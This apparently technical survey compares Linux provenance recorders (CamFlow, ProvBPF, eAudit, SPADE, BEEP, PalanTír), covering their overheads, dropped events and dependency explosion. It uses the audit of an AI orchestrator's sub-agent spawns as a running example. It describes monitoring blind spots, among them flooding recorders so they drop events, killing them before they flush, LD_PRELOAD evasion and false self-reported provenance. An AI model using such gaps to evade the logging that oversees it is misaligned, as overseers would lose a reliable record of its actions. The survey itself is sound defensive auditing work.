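CamFlow's developers acted on the findings and maintain the missing hooks as a separate patch, which CamFlow (2021) describes as making the proposed changes "and more". CamFlow has used such a patch since version 0.3.3. The nine changed files and low overheads reported in 2017 are for version 0.2.1, which did not have the extra hooks. Lim and colleagues cite Georget's work as evidence that every flow inside the kernel passes at least one hook, but this is true, at best, only of a kernel with the patch.

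### Data that arrives after the hook

Even a hook in the right place can fire too early. *Information Flow Tracking for Linux Handling Concurrent System Calls and Shared Memory* (Georget, Jaume and colleagues, 2017) tested trackers that label data and copy the labels whenever a hook reports a flow.

Suppose `cat` tries to read from an empty pipe. The hook fires, the tracker copies the pipe's labels to `cat`, and the read waits for data. A second program then reads a secret file and writes its contents to the pipe. `cat` receives the data and copies it to a new file. The new file has no label linking it to the secret, because the tracker copied the pipe's labels before the secret reached the pipe.

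One line of shell commands was enough to do this on KBlare, a tracker for Linux. Another tracker, Laminar, prevented it by letting only one read or write run at a time, which can make every other program wait for a slow disk or network. The tests did not include CamFlow, but a versioned graph could fail in the same way, with `cat` appearing to read the version of the pipe from before the secret arrived. This timing can occur without an attacker, because the receiving program in an ordinary pipeline often starts reading before there is anything to read.

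Georget and colleagues' tracker, Rfblare, addresses this by treating a flow as lasting from the hook until just before the system call returns. If data reaches the pipe during that period, Rfblare passes the data's labels on to the waiting reader. Georget and colleagues proved with Coq, a program for checking proofs, that this method misses no flow in their model and that any less cautious method would miss some. Rfblare required new hooks at the end of system calls. In a test that compiled the Linux kernel, it increased the time spent in the kernel by 2% to 5% but did not significantly change the total time.

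Shared memory is a harder case, because no hook fires when data passes through it. Rfblare treats the flow as continuous for as long as the memory stays shared. CamFlow similarly treats any data entering or leaving a process as also entering or leaving the memory it shares. Neither method can identify which data the processes exchanged, so both may add false connections.

### Moving the hooks to eBPF

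ProvBPF, which Lim and colleagues presented in 2021, records much the same provenance as CamFlow but uses eBPF programs attached to the LSM hooks. An administrator can change these programs without building a new kernel. Linux has supported eBPF programs at LSM hooks since version 5.7, but ProvBPF needed features that version lacked, so it ran on a modified kernel called saBPF.

The main difficulty was storing the version number that a recorder must keep for every object. eBPF programs usually keep data in separate tables called maps, which have a fixed size. The developer must find a unique key for each object and delete its entry when the object disappears. Linux already let eBPF programs attach data directly to processes, inodes, sockets and control groups (sets of processes whose resources Linux manages together). Lim and colleagues extended this to open files, credentials, messages and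 two other types of object. The kernel deletes the attached data along with the object, and looking it up was about four times faster than using a map.

saBPF also let a recorder attach to one control group. Since each container normally has its own, ProvBPF could record one container without slowing down the others. Linux has had a similar feature since version 6.0, so this part no longer needs a patch. But ProvBPF as published still depends on the patch for its extra storage and for some functions that read kernel data, and eBPF can't supply a security hook that the kernel doesn't have. Houssel and colleagues rate ProvBPF, like CamFlow, as unmaintained.

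On the same machine and with equivalent settings, ProvBPF slowed a kernel compilation by 5% and CamFlow slowed it by 19%. In the mail-server test, ProvBPF's slowdown was 16% and CamFlow's was 42%. Lim and colleagues attribute the difference to when each system applies its settings. CamFlow checks them every time a hook fires, whereas ProvBPF builds them into the program beforehand and leaves out code it won't need. Pasquier, who led the CamFlow work, also helped develop ProvBPF, so unfamiliarity with CamFlow is unlikely to explain its poorer results. CamFlow's slowdowns were well above those measured in 2017, but the version, kernel and machine were all different.

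### What the process-creation hook can't show

The hooks cover process starts well. Georget and colleagues found no gaps for `fork`, `vfork`, `clone` or the two forms of exec. In tests, Houssel and colleagues recorded new processes at the `task_alloc` hook, where their program collected the PID, user, executable name and control group of the process making the request. Kernel threads also trigger this hook, so the program had to filter them out.

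In the two-sub-agent example, `task_alloc` would fire when process 400 creates shell 501 and again when it creates shell 502. The requesting process, user, executable and control group would be the same both times. More hooks fire when each shell loads its program. According to the Linux kernel's *lsm hooks* header, one of them typically works from the file about to run, which is the same for both shells. CamFlow can also record command-line arguments, but these would match too because B and C requested the same command.

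ProvBPF records threads separately, which might help a little. If the orchestrator ran B and C on different threads, the graph would show that a different thread had created each shell, but not which thread was working for B. If the orchestrator handled both agents on one thread, the graph would show the same thread creating both shells.

The hooks don't separate the work inside process 400 any better than system-call records do, so what the process reads for B still appears to affect what it later writes for C.

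An orchestrator could pass an agent's identifier to a shell in an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. CamFlow can record environment variables at exec, but its sample configuration filters them out.

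## How do the kernel mechanisms compare in cost and lost events?

Recorders at system calls and at security hooks can both capture the creation of shells 501 and 502, so the choice between them depends partly on their overhead and how many events reach the log. Houssel and colleagues measured both quantities, first by comparing small eBPF programs that each record one kind of event, then by running complete provenance recorders.

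They used three workloads:

- *Network:* a client opens 50,000 connections to a Python web server.
- *File:* postmark, a benchmark that imitates a mail server, writes 50,000 files of 512 KB each.
- *Process:* a script called shbm runs the `echo` program 50,000 times, one run after another.

The process workload most resembles a tool executor starting shells, since each run of `echo` creates a new process. The small eBPF programs ran on a 24-core machine with Linux 6.1, and all recorded the same few facts about the process that triggered the event. The overheads are for processor time, averaged over ten runs.

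### Four ways to attach an eBPF program

Provenance recorders use four types of eBPF program, which differ in how the kernel gets from the event to the program:

| Type | Where it attaches | How the kernel reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracepoint | Kernel tracepoints, including those at the entry and exit of system calls | A shared dispatcher copies the event's arguments into a record and passes it to every attached program |
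| Kprobe | The start or end of almost any kernel function | An interrupt replaces an instruction, so the processor stops, runs the program and then resumes |
| Tracing | The start or end of almost any kernel function | A *trampoline*, a short piece of code generated for that function, jumps straight to the program |
| LSM | Security hooks | A trampoline jumps to the program by way of the LSM framework |

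Tracing programs added the least overhead to system calls, because they avoid both the interrupt and the copying. But the mechanisms differed little on the process workload, with overheads of 1.15% for tracing programs, 1.22% for tracepoints and 1.30% for kprobes. These figures exclude the second program that would run at the call's exit to read the result.

### The added cost of the verdict

LSM programs can't attach to system calls, so Houssel and colleagues compared them separately at the security hooks, attaching the tracing programs and kprobes to the kernel functions that call the hooks. A program at the start of such a function runs before the security modules decide, so a second program at the end has to collect the decision. An LSM program placed last in the chain, as CamFlow is, doesn't need a second program because it runs after the other modules.

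| Program at the hooks | Network | File | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSM, verdict included | 0.89% | 7.27% | 1.13% |
| Tracing, entry only | 0.82% | 7.01% | 1.04% |
| Tracing, with verdict | 1.22% | 10.01% | 2.04% |
| Kprobe, entry only | 1.10% | 8.99% | 1.10% |
| Kprobe, with verdict | 1.40% | 12.99% | 2.10% |

LSM programs have the lowest overhead when the verdict is included, but they save less than one percentage point on the process workload. They also miss failures that occur after the hook, which a program at system call exit would catch.

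The file workload has higher overhead with every type of program, partly because the kernel does a lot of work at the hook for new files. But that hook fires only when a file is created, while a recorder at system calls has to inspect every open to find the ones that create files. Postmark creates 50,000 files and opens each one again to read it, which makes 100,000 opens. Programs at both system call entry and exit therefore run 200,000 times, compared with 50,000 at the hook.

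### Recording a single container

A machine often runs many containers when only one of them is of interest. A recorder can discard the other containers' events at three points:

- *Before the eBPF program runs.* The recorder attaches the program to one container's control group, and the kernel never runs it for other processes.
- *Inside the program.* The program runs for every event, compares the control group's identifier with the one it wants, and stops if they differ.
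- *After the program.* The program records everything, and software in user space throws away what it doesn't need.

Houssel and colleagues compared these by running two copies of each workload and recording only one. On the process workload, an LSM program added 0.45% overhead with filtering beforehand, 0.85% with filtering inside and 1.66% with filtering afterwards. Filtering afterwards also doubled the number of records written.

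Of the four types, only LSM programs can filter events before the program runs, and much of their advantage depends on this. When both types filtered inside the program, a tracing program added 0.57% overhead on the process workload, compared with 0.85% for the LSM program. The need for Linux 6.0 or later is becoming less of an obstacle, since the last two older kernels with long-term support, 5.10 and 5.15, lose that support in December 2026.

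### Complete recorders

The differences were far larger when Houssel and colleagues tested complete recorders. They ran each recorder with its default settings in a Fedora 35 virtual machine. They estimated the loss in the process workload by counting how many of the 50,000 process creations reached the log.

| Recorder | Capture point | Extra processor time | Events lost | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
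| eAudit | System calls, through tracepoints | 5.9% network, 12% file | None | Stream of calls |
| SPADE | System calls, through Linux Audit | 13.4% process | 91–99% | Graph |
| CamFlow | Security hooks in a patched kernel | 55% network, 45% file | About 95% network, 96% file, none in process | Graph |

ProvBPF and ConProv, a 2024 recorder for containers, also lost most events in most workloads. ConProv lost over 97% of events even though it monitors only nine places in the kernel.

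SPADE and eAudit both record system calls, yet SPADE lost nearly all events and eAudit lost none, so the capture point does not explain these losses. Houssel and colleagues attribute eAudit's result to its buffers and to the fact that it doesn't build a graph. For the process workload, eAudit output a stream of 4.1 million edges, which other software would still have to turn into a graph. The benchmark doesn't measure that later step, which favours eAudit over recorders that build the graph as they go.

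CamFlow had the most encouraging result for spawn edges on the process workload, capturing all 50,000 creations in a graph of 351,000 nodes. But it lost events in an earlier test that also used shbm, which Sekar, Kimm and Aich reported in the 2024 paper that introduced the eAudit recorder. The losses stopped only when they slowed the script to an eighth of its normal speed. They had CamFlow record every process, used a machine with only two cores, and counted `execve` calls instead of process creations. Any of these could account for the difference, so someone who wants to rely on CamFlow for spawn edges would need to repeat the test on their own machine.

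### Default settings and stress loads

Default settings probably helped eAudit. Its developers used Postmark, shbm and the web-server test among their seven benchmarks, and shbm comes from their paper. They chose eAudit's default buffer sizes after experiments on several of the seven. The other recorders' defaults may suit different workloads, and may deliberately omit some of the events that the test counted.

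The choice of Fedora may have hurt the existing recorders. Sekar and colleagues noticed that recent Fedora versions compress files by default, which slows disk writes, and that these recorders lost much more data as a result.

All three workloads also run as fast as the machine allows, which few real programs do for long. To find out how much this matters, Sekar and colleagues inserted pauses into postmark and shbm. At full speed on postmark, CamFlow lost about 66% of file creations and deletions, and ProvBPF lost about 98%. The losses shrank as the pauses grew. CamFlow's user-space program, `camflowd`, used a full processor core whenever events were lost, and it kept up only when postmark was slowed by a factor of 16. sysdig, a widely used monitoring tool, kept up only when postmark was slowed by a factor of about three.

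An ordinary machine would therefore lose less than these benchmarks suggest. Compiling the Linux kernel, for example, takes a lot of processor time but makes relatively few system calls, and sysdig recorded almost all of them. A coding agent that spends its time compiling and waiting for a model to respond may be closer to this case than to shbm. The stress tests are still relevant to security because, as Sekar and colleagues point out, an attacker can wait for a busy period or create one, then act while the recorder is dropping most events.

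Linux Audit seems to respond to overload either by slowing programs down or by losing events. In tests by Sekar and colleagues, auditd lost nothing, apparently because it made the programs wait until it could keep up. shbm took about five times as long and postmark about eight times. *Ellipsis* (2022), a paper on auditing computers that have to meet strict deadlines, reports that events are lost instead, because the kernel puts each record in a buffer and lets the program continue at once while a background process empties the buffer. If calls arrive faster than that process can work, the buffer overflows.

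SPADE's losses could therefore have occurred in the kernel's buffer or later, while SPADE was building the graph. Houssel and colleagues report only the total.

### How eAudit keeps up

A simple eBPF recorder sends each record to user space immediately. Sekar and colleagues estimated that a 12-core machine takes about 0.8 microseconds to queue each record and 2.9 to wake the program that reads the queue. At 3.7 microseconds per system call, the recorder can handle a few hundred thousand calls per second, while programs running on several cores can make millions.

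eAudit spreads these costs over many calls:

1. An eBPF program encodes the call compactly, with one byte for the type of event and short forms for small numbers. On postmark, the average record takes 17 bytes, compared with 175 for sysdig and 850 for auditd.
2. Each core collects records in a small buffer of its own, so the cores don't have to wait for each other.
3. When a core's buffer holds *p* records, eAudit puts them all in a shared queue as one message.
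4. After every *w* messages, the kernel wakes a user-space program, which writes the records to the log.

If *t*<sub>q</sub> is the time to queue a message and *t*<sub>s</sub> the time to wake the reader, the buffering cost per call is

*t*<sub>q</sub> / *p* + *t*<sub>s</sub> / (*w* × *p*)

With the default settings of *p* = 100 and *w* = 8, this comes to 0.8/100 + 2.9/800, or about 0.01 microseconds. Collecting and copying each record also adds a fixed overhead, which the buffers don't reduce.

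With larger buffers, an attacker who takes over the machine can destroy more records by killing the recorder before it writes them out. With *N* cores, up to (*N* + *w*) × *p* records can be waiting in memory, which is 2,000 on a 12-core machine. Sekar and colleagues gave equal weight to overhead and waiting records, and found that the best value of *w* is √(*N* × *t*<sub>s</sub> / *t*<sub>q</sub>), or about 7 for the 12-core machine. Any value from 5 to 10 works almost as well, so users don't need to measure their own machines first.

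eAudit also gives each type of call a weight, and it empties a core's buffer early when the weights add up to a set limit. By default a single `execve` is enough, as are eight process creations. No record stays in a core's buffer for more than about 16 milliseconds. On 12-core loads, about 1,000 records were waiting at a typical moment, and only two or three of them were of the most critical kind. For sysdig the total was about 188,000.

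eAudit lost nothing in any of the seven benchmarks, on 1 to 12 cores, even when a test program made about 17 million calls per second. When Sekar and colleagues switched off the buffering, the same recorder lost more than half of the events in many of the multicore tests. This is good evidence that the buffers prevent the loss, since the capture point stayed the same.

The benchmarks took 18% longer on average with eAudit running, or 5.8% longer excluding the three that make system calls at the highest possible rate.

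### System calls or security hooks?

Sekar and colleagues chose system calls mainly so that eAudit could run on ordinary Linux installations. Tracepoints are available almost everywhere, but on some distributions, including Ubuntu at the time, eBPF programs could use the kernel's security (LSM) hooks only after someone rebuilt the kernel with different options. Programs at those hooks can also refuse operations, so a faulty one could do more damage. Recorders at the hooks capture some events that correspond to no system call, but Sekar and colleagues argue that nobody has shown these events to matter in investigating attacks.

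Houssel and colleagues prefer the hooks because they supply the verdict with little overhead, allow filtering by container and resist changes to a call's arguments. They still consider the hooks' completeness an open question. Houssel and two colleagues raised the same doubt a year earlier in *Towards Provenance for Cybersecurity in Cloud-Native Production Infrastructure*, because the hooks distinguish operations less finely than system calls do.

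The measurements don't show whether hooks or system calls are the better place to record, because the two differ by a few percentage points at most, while poorly designed buffers and storage can lose nearly all events. eAudit's buffers would probably also help a recorder at the hooks. Sekar and colleagues expect their techniques to work in other eBPF recorders, but neither group tested LSM programs with this kind of buffering.

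### Earlier comparisons

Before eBPF became common, *Trade-offs in Automatic Provenance Capture* (Stamatogiannakis, Kazmi and colleagues, 2016) compared three ways of supplying SPADE with events. The first used strace. The second, LLVMTrace, added recording code to a program's functions during compilation. The third, DataTracker, followed individual bytes through a running program. The comparison used UnixBench, a suite that repeats basic operations as fast as it can.

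| Operation | strace | LLVMTrace | DataTracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a process | 2.3 times slower | 5,376 times slower | 617 times slower |
| Loading a new program | 3.4 times slower | 1.3 times slower | 2,857 times slower |
| A minimal system call | 136 times slower | 1.6 times slower | 64 times slower |

The last row shows how much strace slows a program by stopping it twice at every call. The same stops add proportionally less time to process creation, which takes the kernel much longer than a minimal call. LLVMTrace's result for process creation looks like a fault because it is far out of line with its other results. Stamatogiannakis and colleagues don't discuss it. They warn that their three tools are typical examples, not the fastest of their kind.

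*Expressiveness Benchmarking for System-Level Provenance* (Chan, Gehani and colleagues, 2017) compared by hand what SPADE and OPUS put in their graphs, one system call at a time. OPUS records calls to the C library instead of working in the kernel. The paper found, for instance, that SPADE recorded a change of user but not the very similar change of group, which a later version of SPADE added. ProvMark then automated the method and extended it to CamFlow.

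ProvMark showed that different recorders can produce very different graphs of the same action. When a program renames a file, SPADE draws one node for the old name and one for the new. CamFlow attaches the new path to the file, and the old path doesn't appear in the result. OPUS creates about a dozen nodes. Chan and colleagues had each recorder's developers check its results, and the developers considered all three graphs correct. An analyst who wrote a query to find renamed files in one recorder's graph would have to rewrite it for another's.

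Coverage was better for the system calls that start programs. CamFlow recorded `fork`, `vfork`, `clone` and `execve` correctly, while OPUS missed `clone`. These results are for versions from 2019 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what SPADE and CamFlow record now.

### Blind spots and dropped events

Each ProvMark test makes only one or two calls of interest, which is unlikely to overflow any buffer. An empty graph therefore probably means that the recorder can't capture the call or is configured to exclude it. The process workload, by contrast, counts process creations, which both SPADE and CamFlow can record. When SPADE loses more than 90% of them, its pipeline most likely dropped them.

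The two failures look the same in a finished graph because both leave an edge missing. Running a workload with a known number of events twice, once slowly and once at full speed, can help distinguish them. Events missing from both runs suggest a blind spot or a setting, while events missing only from the fast run suggest dropped records. Larger buffers, earlier filtering or a faster log might prevent the loss of a record of shell 502, but none of them would add the creation of sub-agents B and C to a kernel log.

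## What can only an instrumented program or library record?

Kernel records don't show which of a process's inputs affected which output, so a process that handles many files seems to have far more dependencies than it really does. Suppose a program reads 100 photographs before writing a smaller copy of each. The kernel records only the 100 reads and 100 writes. From that record, each copy could depend on any of the photographs, which makes 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible dependencies, although only 100 are real.

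If the program instead finished each photograph before reading the next, the first copy could depend on one photograph, the second on two and the last on all 100. That gives 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 possible dependencies, of which 4,950 are false.

Researchers call this problem *dependency explosion*. In both versions of the example, the number of possible dependencies grows roughly with the square of the number of files, so the problem is worst for browsers, servers and other programs that run for days.

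*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) describes a simulated attack in which a user clicked a link in a phishing email and Firefox downloaded a program that opened a back door. Although the user had visited only 11 websites in 29 minutes, the graph built from Linux Audit linked the malicious file to Firefox, and Firefox to 225 network connections. Timing didn't identify the malicious connection, because the one closest to the file's creation was to Google. Firefox hands file writes to a separate thread, and 21 harmless connections were active between the visit to the malicious page and the write.

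A recorder needs information from inside the program to remove the false dependencies. The least intrusive way to get some of it is to intercept the program's calls to its libraries.

### Intercepting library calls

Most Linux programs use a shared copy of the C library. When a program starts, the *dynamic linker* loads the library and connects the program's calls to it. Setting the environment variable `LD_PRELOAD` makes the linker load another library first. If that library has its own `open` function, the program calls that function instead, which can log the call and then pass it to the C library's `open`. The user needs neither the program's source code nor administrator rights.

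*Application-agnostic Provenance Auditing for HPC Systems Using libc Interposition* (Barnstorf, 2026) describes a recorder for high-performance computing clusters built with this method. The recorder logs which files each job uses and which processes it starts, and it preserves files so that a researcher can repeat the job. It worked correctly on C and Python programs, including some with complex process trees, but it repeatedly crashed highly concurrent programs, even after Barnstorf cut the interception code to a minimum.

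Most of the overhead came from finding the path for each file descriptor, which is also a problem for system-call recorders. Barnstorf concludes that kernel instrumentation is the most promising direction for future work, partly because it doesn't interfere with the programs it records.

A recorder loaded through `LD_PRELOAD` misses some activity. A statically linked program contains its own copy of the C library, so the dynamic linker has no calls to redirect. A program can also make system calls without going through the C library, as Go programs commonly do on Linux. Child processes normally inherit the `LD_PRELOAD` variable, but a parent can start a child with a clean environment, and the recorder then misses everything the child does.

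Attackers can use `LD_PRELOAD` too. Irshad and colleagues report that the attackers in the fourth DARPA exercise used it to load a malicious library into a network tool. Changing the variable required no system call, so TRACE did not record the change, but it did record the tool loading the library.

Intercepting the C library doesn't solve dependency explosion, because a replacement `read` function receives much the same information as a system-call recorder. Solving it also requires recording when the program moves from one task to another.

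### Splitting a process into units of work

Lee and colleagues' system, BEEP, gets this information from a program's *event loop*, the code that waits for a request, handles it and goes back to waiting. They examined 94 long-running programs, from web servers to text editors, and found such a loop in all of them. BEEP treats each pass through the loop as a *unit*, so an output depends only on the inputs to its own unit and to any units that passed work to it.

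BEEP needs only the compiled program, not its source code. It works in four steps:

1. *Training.* A user runs the program one to three times under a tracing tool that logs its loops, system calls and memory accesses. The program runs 10 to 200 times slower than normal during this step.
2. *Finding the units.* BEEP looks for loops that perform input or output and are either outermost or directly inside an outermost loop. Firefox has 25,564 loops, and BEEP selects nine.
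3. *Finding the hand-offs.* A single request may pass through several units. In the Apache web server, one thread accepts a connection and puts it in a queue, and another thread takes it out and replies. BEEP looks for objects in memory that pass between units like this. It ignores objects that every unit uses, such as a shared log buffer.
4. *Rewriting the program.* BEEP adds code that makes a specially marked system call at each unit boundary and hand-off.

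Linux Audit logs these marked calls along with the program's ordinary ones. The boundary markers therefore appear in the same log as the events they separate, with the same process ID, so an analyst doesn't have to match two sets of records.

Lee and colleagues compared the resulting graphs with those from Linux Audit alone:

| Investigation | Edges, Linux Audit alone | Edges, with BEEP |
|---|---|---|
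| Tracing the back door to the phishing email | 354 | 23 |
| Finding the damage after a break-in through a file server | 2,135 | 4 |
| Finding which secret file an employee leaked | 51 | 6 |
| Tracing the origins of 100 files (average) | 786 | 67 |

In the break-in, the attacker edited the file where the bash shell keeps its command history. Every new shell reads that file when it starts, so in the ordinary graph the attacker seemed to have influenced every command the user ran afterwards. These false dependencies disappeared when BEEP put the reading of the history file in a different unit from the later commands.

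In all three attacks, BEEP's smaller graph contained the correct answer. The result for the 100 files is weaker evidence because Lee and colleagues compared only the sizes of the graphs, and a graph can also be small because real dependencies are missing. BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4% and enlarged the log by 12% on average, though by 37% for Firefox.

BEEP's main weakness is its reliance on training runs. If they never exercise the route that a request takes through the program, BEEP may not record the hand-off and so lose a real dependency. Lee and colleagues consider this unlikely because a program's main routes seldom change. A program that nobody has prepared this way still appears as a single unit. This does little harm for a short command that does one job, but for a long-running child process it would bring back the false dependencies.

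TRACE uses the same kind of unit but finds the hand-offs through static analysis instead of training runs. The analysis searches a program's code, without running it, for data structures that several threads share. In Irshad and colleagues' first version, Firefox reported every relevant read and write of shared memory. In the final version, Firefox identifies the hand-offs itself and reports only the last one between any two units. Across three browser benchmarks, the average slowdown fell from 452% to 18%, and the extra log data from 3,984% to 10%.

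Even 18% is far more than BEEP's slowdown for Firefox, but the tests used different benchmarks and TRACE's Firefox was a much newer version. TRACE's improvement suggests that the slowdown depends heavily on how much internal activity the program reports.

*MPI*, a 2017 paper on "multiple perspective" attack investigation, divides programs by task instead of by loop. A programmer marks the parts of the source code that represent a task, and a tool adds code to record when the program switches tasks. In slides on the method, Ma (2017) shows Firefox divided by website and the file-sharing program Transmission divided by input file. The method needs no training, and the paper reports cleaner graphs and much lower overhead than BEEP's. But Ma acknowledges that it requires source code and some manual annotation. In *autoMPI*, Alhanahnah, Ma and colleagues (2022) set out to automate the annotation.

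Dividing by task would suit the two-sub-agent example better than dividing by loop. If process 400 serves B and C from one event loop, a single pass through the loop might do work for both agents, and either agent's job could take many passes. A programmer could instead mark the data structure that holds each agent's message history. The log would then show whether process 400 was working for B or C when it created shell 501.

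### Reusing application logs

Many programs already write logs about their tasks, and CamFlow can add these to its graph. Pasquier and colleagues changed one line in a web server's configuration so that the server wrote its error log to a special file that CamFlow provides. CamFlow turns each message into a node and attaches it to the version of the process that wrote it. A reader can then see that some network traffic was a client's request and the server's reply. But CamFlow doesn't interpret the messages, so other software must analyse them before they can be used to remove false dependencies.

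OmegaLog uses log messages to divide a program's activity into units. According to Irshad and colleagues, it analyses the program beforehand, then combines the program's log with Linux Audit's at runtime. Unlike BEEP and MPI, it doesn't require adding code to the program.

Programmers didn't write these messages to mark boundaries, however. One server might log a request before it reads the file, and another only after it has sent the reply. Irshad and colleagues object that programmers choose when to log a message, so it may not belong with the system calls around it. Zeng, Zhang and Liang (2022), in *PalanTír*, add that the quality of logs varies because developers have few firm guidelines on what to record. Both groups built competing systems, but their objections seem sound. OmegaLog can't find the boundaries of a task if the program logs nothing about it, and a careless message could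 lead it to put an event in the wrong unit.

### Programs that disclose their own provenance

A developer can also write a program to report its provenance. *Issues in Automatic Provenance Collection* (Braun, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2006) calls this *disclosed* provenance, in contrast to *observed* provenance, which a system infers by watching programs run. Disclosed provenance usually carries more meaning, but it exists only for programs whose developers have added it.

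The second version of PASS combines the two. Muniswamy-Reddy, Braun and colleagues, in *Layering in Provenance Systems* (2009), describe an interface of six calls through which programs can disclose provenance. Three of them do most of the work:

- `pass_read` returns data together with the identity and exact version of the file it came from.
- `pass_write` writes data together with the program's account of where the data came from.
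- `pass_mkobj` creates a node for something the kernel doesn't know about, such as a browsing session.

The other three create new versions, reopen earlier nodes and save provenance to disk.

Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues adapted a text-based web browser to use this interface. For each file it downloads, the browser reports the file's web address, the page the user was viewing and the browsing session. PASS keeps this information with the file, even if the user renames or copies it. An ordinary browser loses track of a file that the user moves, and the kernel alone would record only that the browser had written it.

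A research group at Iowa State University had stored the results of about 400 experiments in XML files. A Python script read all the files to find the ones it needed, then drew a plot from those. PASS recorded that the plot depended on every file. Wrappers around the script's Python functions showed which XML documents it had used, but not which files they came from. Together, the two records identified the files used in the plot.

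The same group later found that an upgraded Python library contained a faulty calculation. The kernel's record showed which results came from runs with the new library, and the wrappers showed which runs had called the faulty routine. The researchers needed both to find the results they could no longer trust.

Adding disclosure to existing software can take a lot of work. The Python wrappers recorded function calls but did not trace data through built-in operators, such as addition. In Firefox, page visits and file writes are handled by separate code, so connecting them would have required extensive changes.

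PASS slowed the test workloads by 1% to 23%, but most of them used only the kernel's own recording, so this range doesn't measure the overhead of disclosure. A workflow program that disclosed its provenance ran 1.4% slower, but it spent most of its time computing, which would have hidden much of the overhead.

### Attaching claims to kernel events

Disclosed provenance is a program's own account of its work, so it may be false and describe something that never happened. A kernel event is an observation of the program, so the write it records did happen, even if the program wrote the file purely to mislead an investigator.

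Layered systems keep both kinds of record and attach the program's claims to kernel objects. When a program calls `pass_write`, it sends its claim with the data, and PASS adds its own record that the program wrote to the file. In CamFlow, the program identifies an object by its file descriptor, and CamFlow attaches the claim to a specific version of that object. Both programs use a handle from the kernel, so nobody has to match the records later by time or text.

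An orchestrator could use such an interface to record its sub-agents. On PASS, process 400 could create one node for B and another for C, much as the browser did for a session. On CamFlow, if process 400 read shell 501's output through a pipe, it could annotate the pipe to show that it was for B. The kernel's own events would connect the pipe to the shell. Neither system would need built-in support for sub-agents.

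An orchestrator could also attach the wrong label, and LPM goes some way towards guarding against false claims. Bates and colleagues modified ImageMagick, a set of image-editing programs, whose `mogrify` command can convert many images in one run. If it converts `a.png` and `b.png` to JPEG format, the kernel's record makes both new files appear to depend on both old ones. The modified version reports which input produced which output. LPM handles each report as follows:

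1. `mogrify` connects to LPM's recorder through a local socket and sends its claim.
2. The recorder gets the sender's PID from the socket and uses `/proc` to find the program's file.
3. It looks up the cryptographic hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) that the kernel computed for the program before running it, and compares this with the hash of an approved version.
4. If they match, it adds an edge from `a.jpg` to `a.png` and leaves the kernel's own edges in place.

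This procedure checks which program made the claim, but not whether the claim is true. An approved program may contain bugs, and Bates and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who takes over the program after it starts can forge provenance. The check would also do little for an orchestrator written in Python, because the program file the recorder finds through `/proc` would be the Python interpreter, which has the same hash whatever script it runs.

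Kernel events can expose some false claims. Suppose `mogrify` reports that `a.jpg` came from `c.png`, but the kernel has no record of `mogrify` reading `c.png`. Either the claim is false or the recorder lost an event. But if `mogrify` swaps `a.png` and `b.png` in its report, the kernel's record can't reveal the mistake, because `mogrify` read both files.

Claims can also be incomplete. An investigator who kept only the 100 dependencies a program reported and discarded the other 9,900 might lose a real one that the program left out. It is safer to keep the observed edges and use the claims to decide where to look first.

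### Tracing the processor instead

Zeng and colleagues designed PalanTír to find the real dependencies without changing the program or relying on its logs. It uses Intel Processor Trace, a hardware feature that records which way a program goes at each branch. With a copy of the program's code, PalanTír can then reconstruct every instruction that ran. It combines this trace with Linux Audit in three steps:

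1. Before the program runs, PalanTír analyses its code and summarises how each short block of instructions can move data.
2. While the program runs, the processor writes the trace, and a kernel module keeps a separate trace for each process and thread. Linux Audit records the system calls as usual.
3. During an investigation, PalanTír follows data through the trace from each input call to the output calls it reaches. It matches the system-call instructions in the trace with the entries in the audit log by their order.

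Zeng and colleagues tested PalanTír on four simulated attacks involving seven programs. It identified the source or destination of the data in each attack, with no false or missing results. This is promising, but four simulated attacks are too few to estimate an error rate.

On top of Linux Audit, tracing slowed a set of processor benchmarks by 4.5% on average and common Linux applications by 3.7%. Individual programs slowed by 1% to 28%, and those that branch most often slowed the most. The initial analysis took about 12 seconds for the web server Lighttpd and 55 minutes for the compression program Zip, and someone has to repeat it after every update to the program.

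Storage is a bigger obstacle, because tracing a whole server that one student used for everyday work produced 98 to 112 GB of data a day. An administrator can limit tracing to selected programs and delete each trace once PalanTír has analysed it. But the analysis then has to run regularly, because people often discover an attack weeks after it happened, and waiting until then would mean storing all the traces in the meantime.

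Matching by order could also cause errors if Linux Audit dropped a call from its log, because PalanTír might then pair later entries with the wrong instructions. PalanTír can work out from the trace which system call each instruction made. That would reveal some of these errors, but perhaps not a missing call in a long run of identical reads. Zeng and colleagues don't report a test with missing audit records.

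PalanTír can't analyse programs with graphical interfaces or code that a program generates while it runs. The second restriction would rule out much of the software written for Node.js, which compiles JavaScript during execution. Python would also be difficult, because the processor's trace would show the Python interpreter's instructions instead of the lines of the script. The tests used only programs compiled in advance, mostly from C or C++.

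If PalanTír could analyse an orchestrator, the trace might show that text from a particular model response became the command for shell 501, but not which sub-agent the response belonged to.

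## What do the orchestrator and the model runtime know about a new agent?

When a model response contains a request for a shell command, the orchestrator has to run the command and add its output to the right sub-agent's message history. It must therefore have stored whether the request belongs to B or C. Process 400 already holds this link, which the kernel records lack, and only has to write it to a log.

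### How an orchestrator creates a sub-agent

Frameworks differ in the details, but a typical sequence is short:

1. The model working for agent A returns a tool call, such as `start_agent`, with a description of a task.
2. The orchestrator sets up a new message history for B, containing B's instructions and task. It may also copy part of A's history.
3. It gives B a list of tools, which can be shorter than A's.
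4. It sends the history and the list to the model runtime, carries out any tool calls that come back, and repeats this until the model gives a final answer.
5. It returns that answer to A as the result of A's tool call.

None of these steps requires a new process, although an orchestrator can choose to run a sub-agent in its own process or container.

By the third step, the orchestrator has everything it needs to record a spawn edge. For B and C, it could write:

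| Field | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Child | B | C |
| Parent | A | A |
| Triggering tool call | `call-17` | `call-18` |
| Task | Update the sales report | Check that the report script still works |
| Tools | Shell, file editor | Shell |
| Permissions | Write to `/srv/reports` | Write to `/tmp` |

The triggering tool call is probably the most useful field for an investigator, who can trace it to the model response that contained it and then to the messages the model had received.

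Permissions need their own field because a sub-agent's permissions may differ from its parent's. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that sub-agents can have separate memories and independent credentials. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, found that agent logs commonly include inputs, outputs and timings, but less often include permissions or the agent's stated reasons.

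### Agent spans in OpenTelemetry

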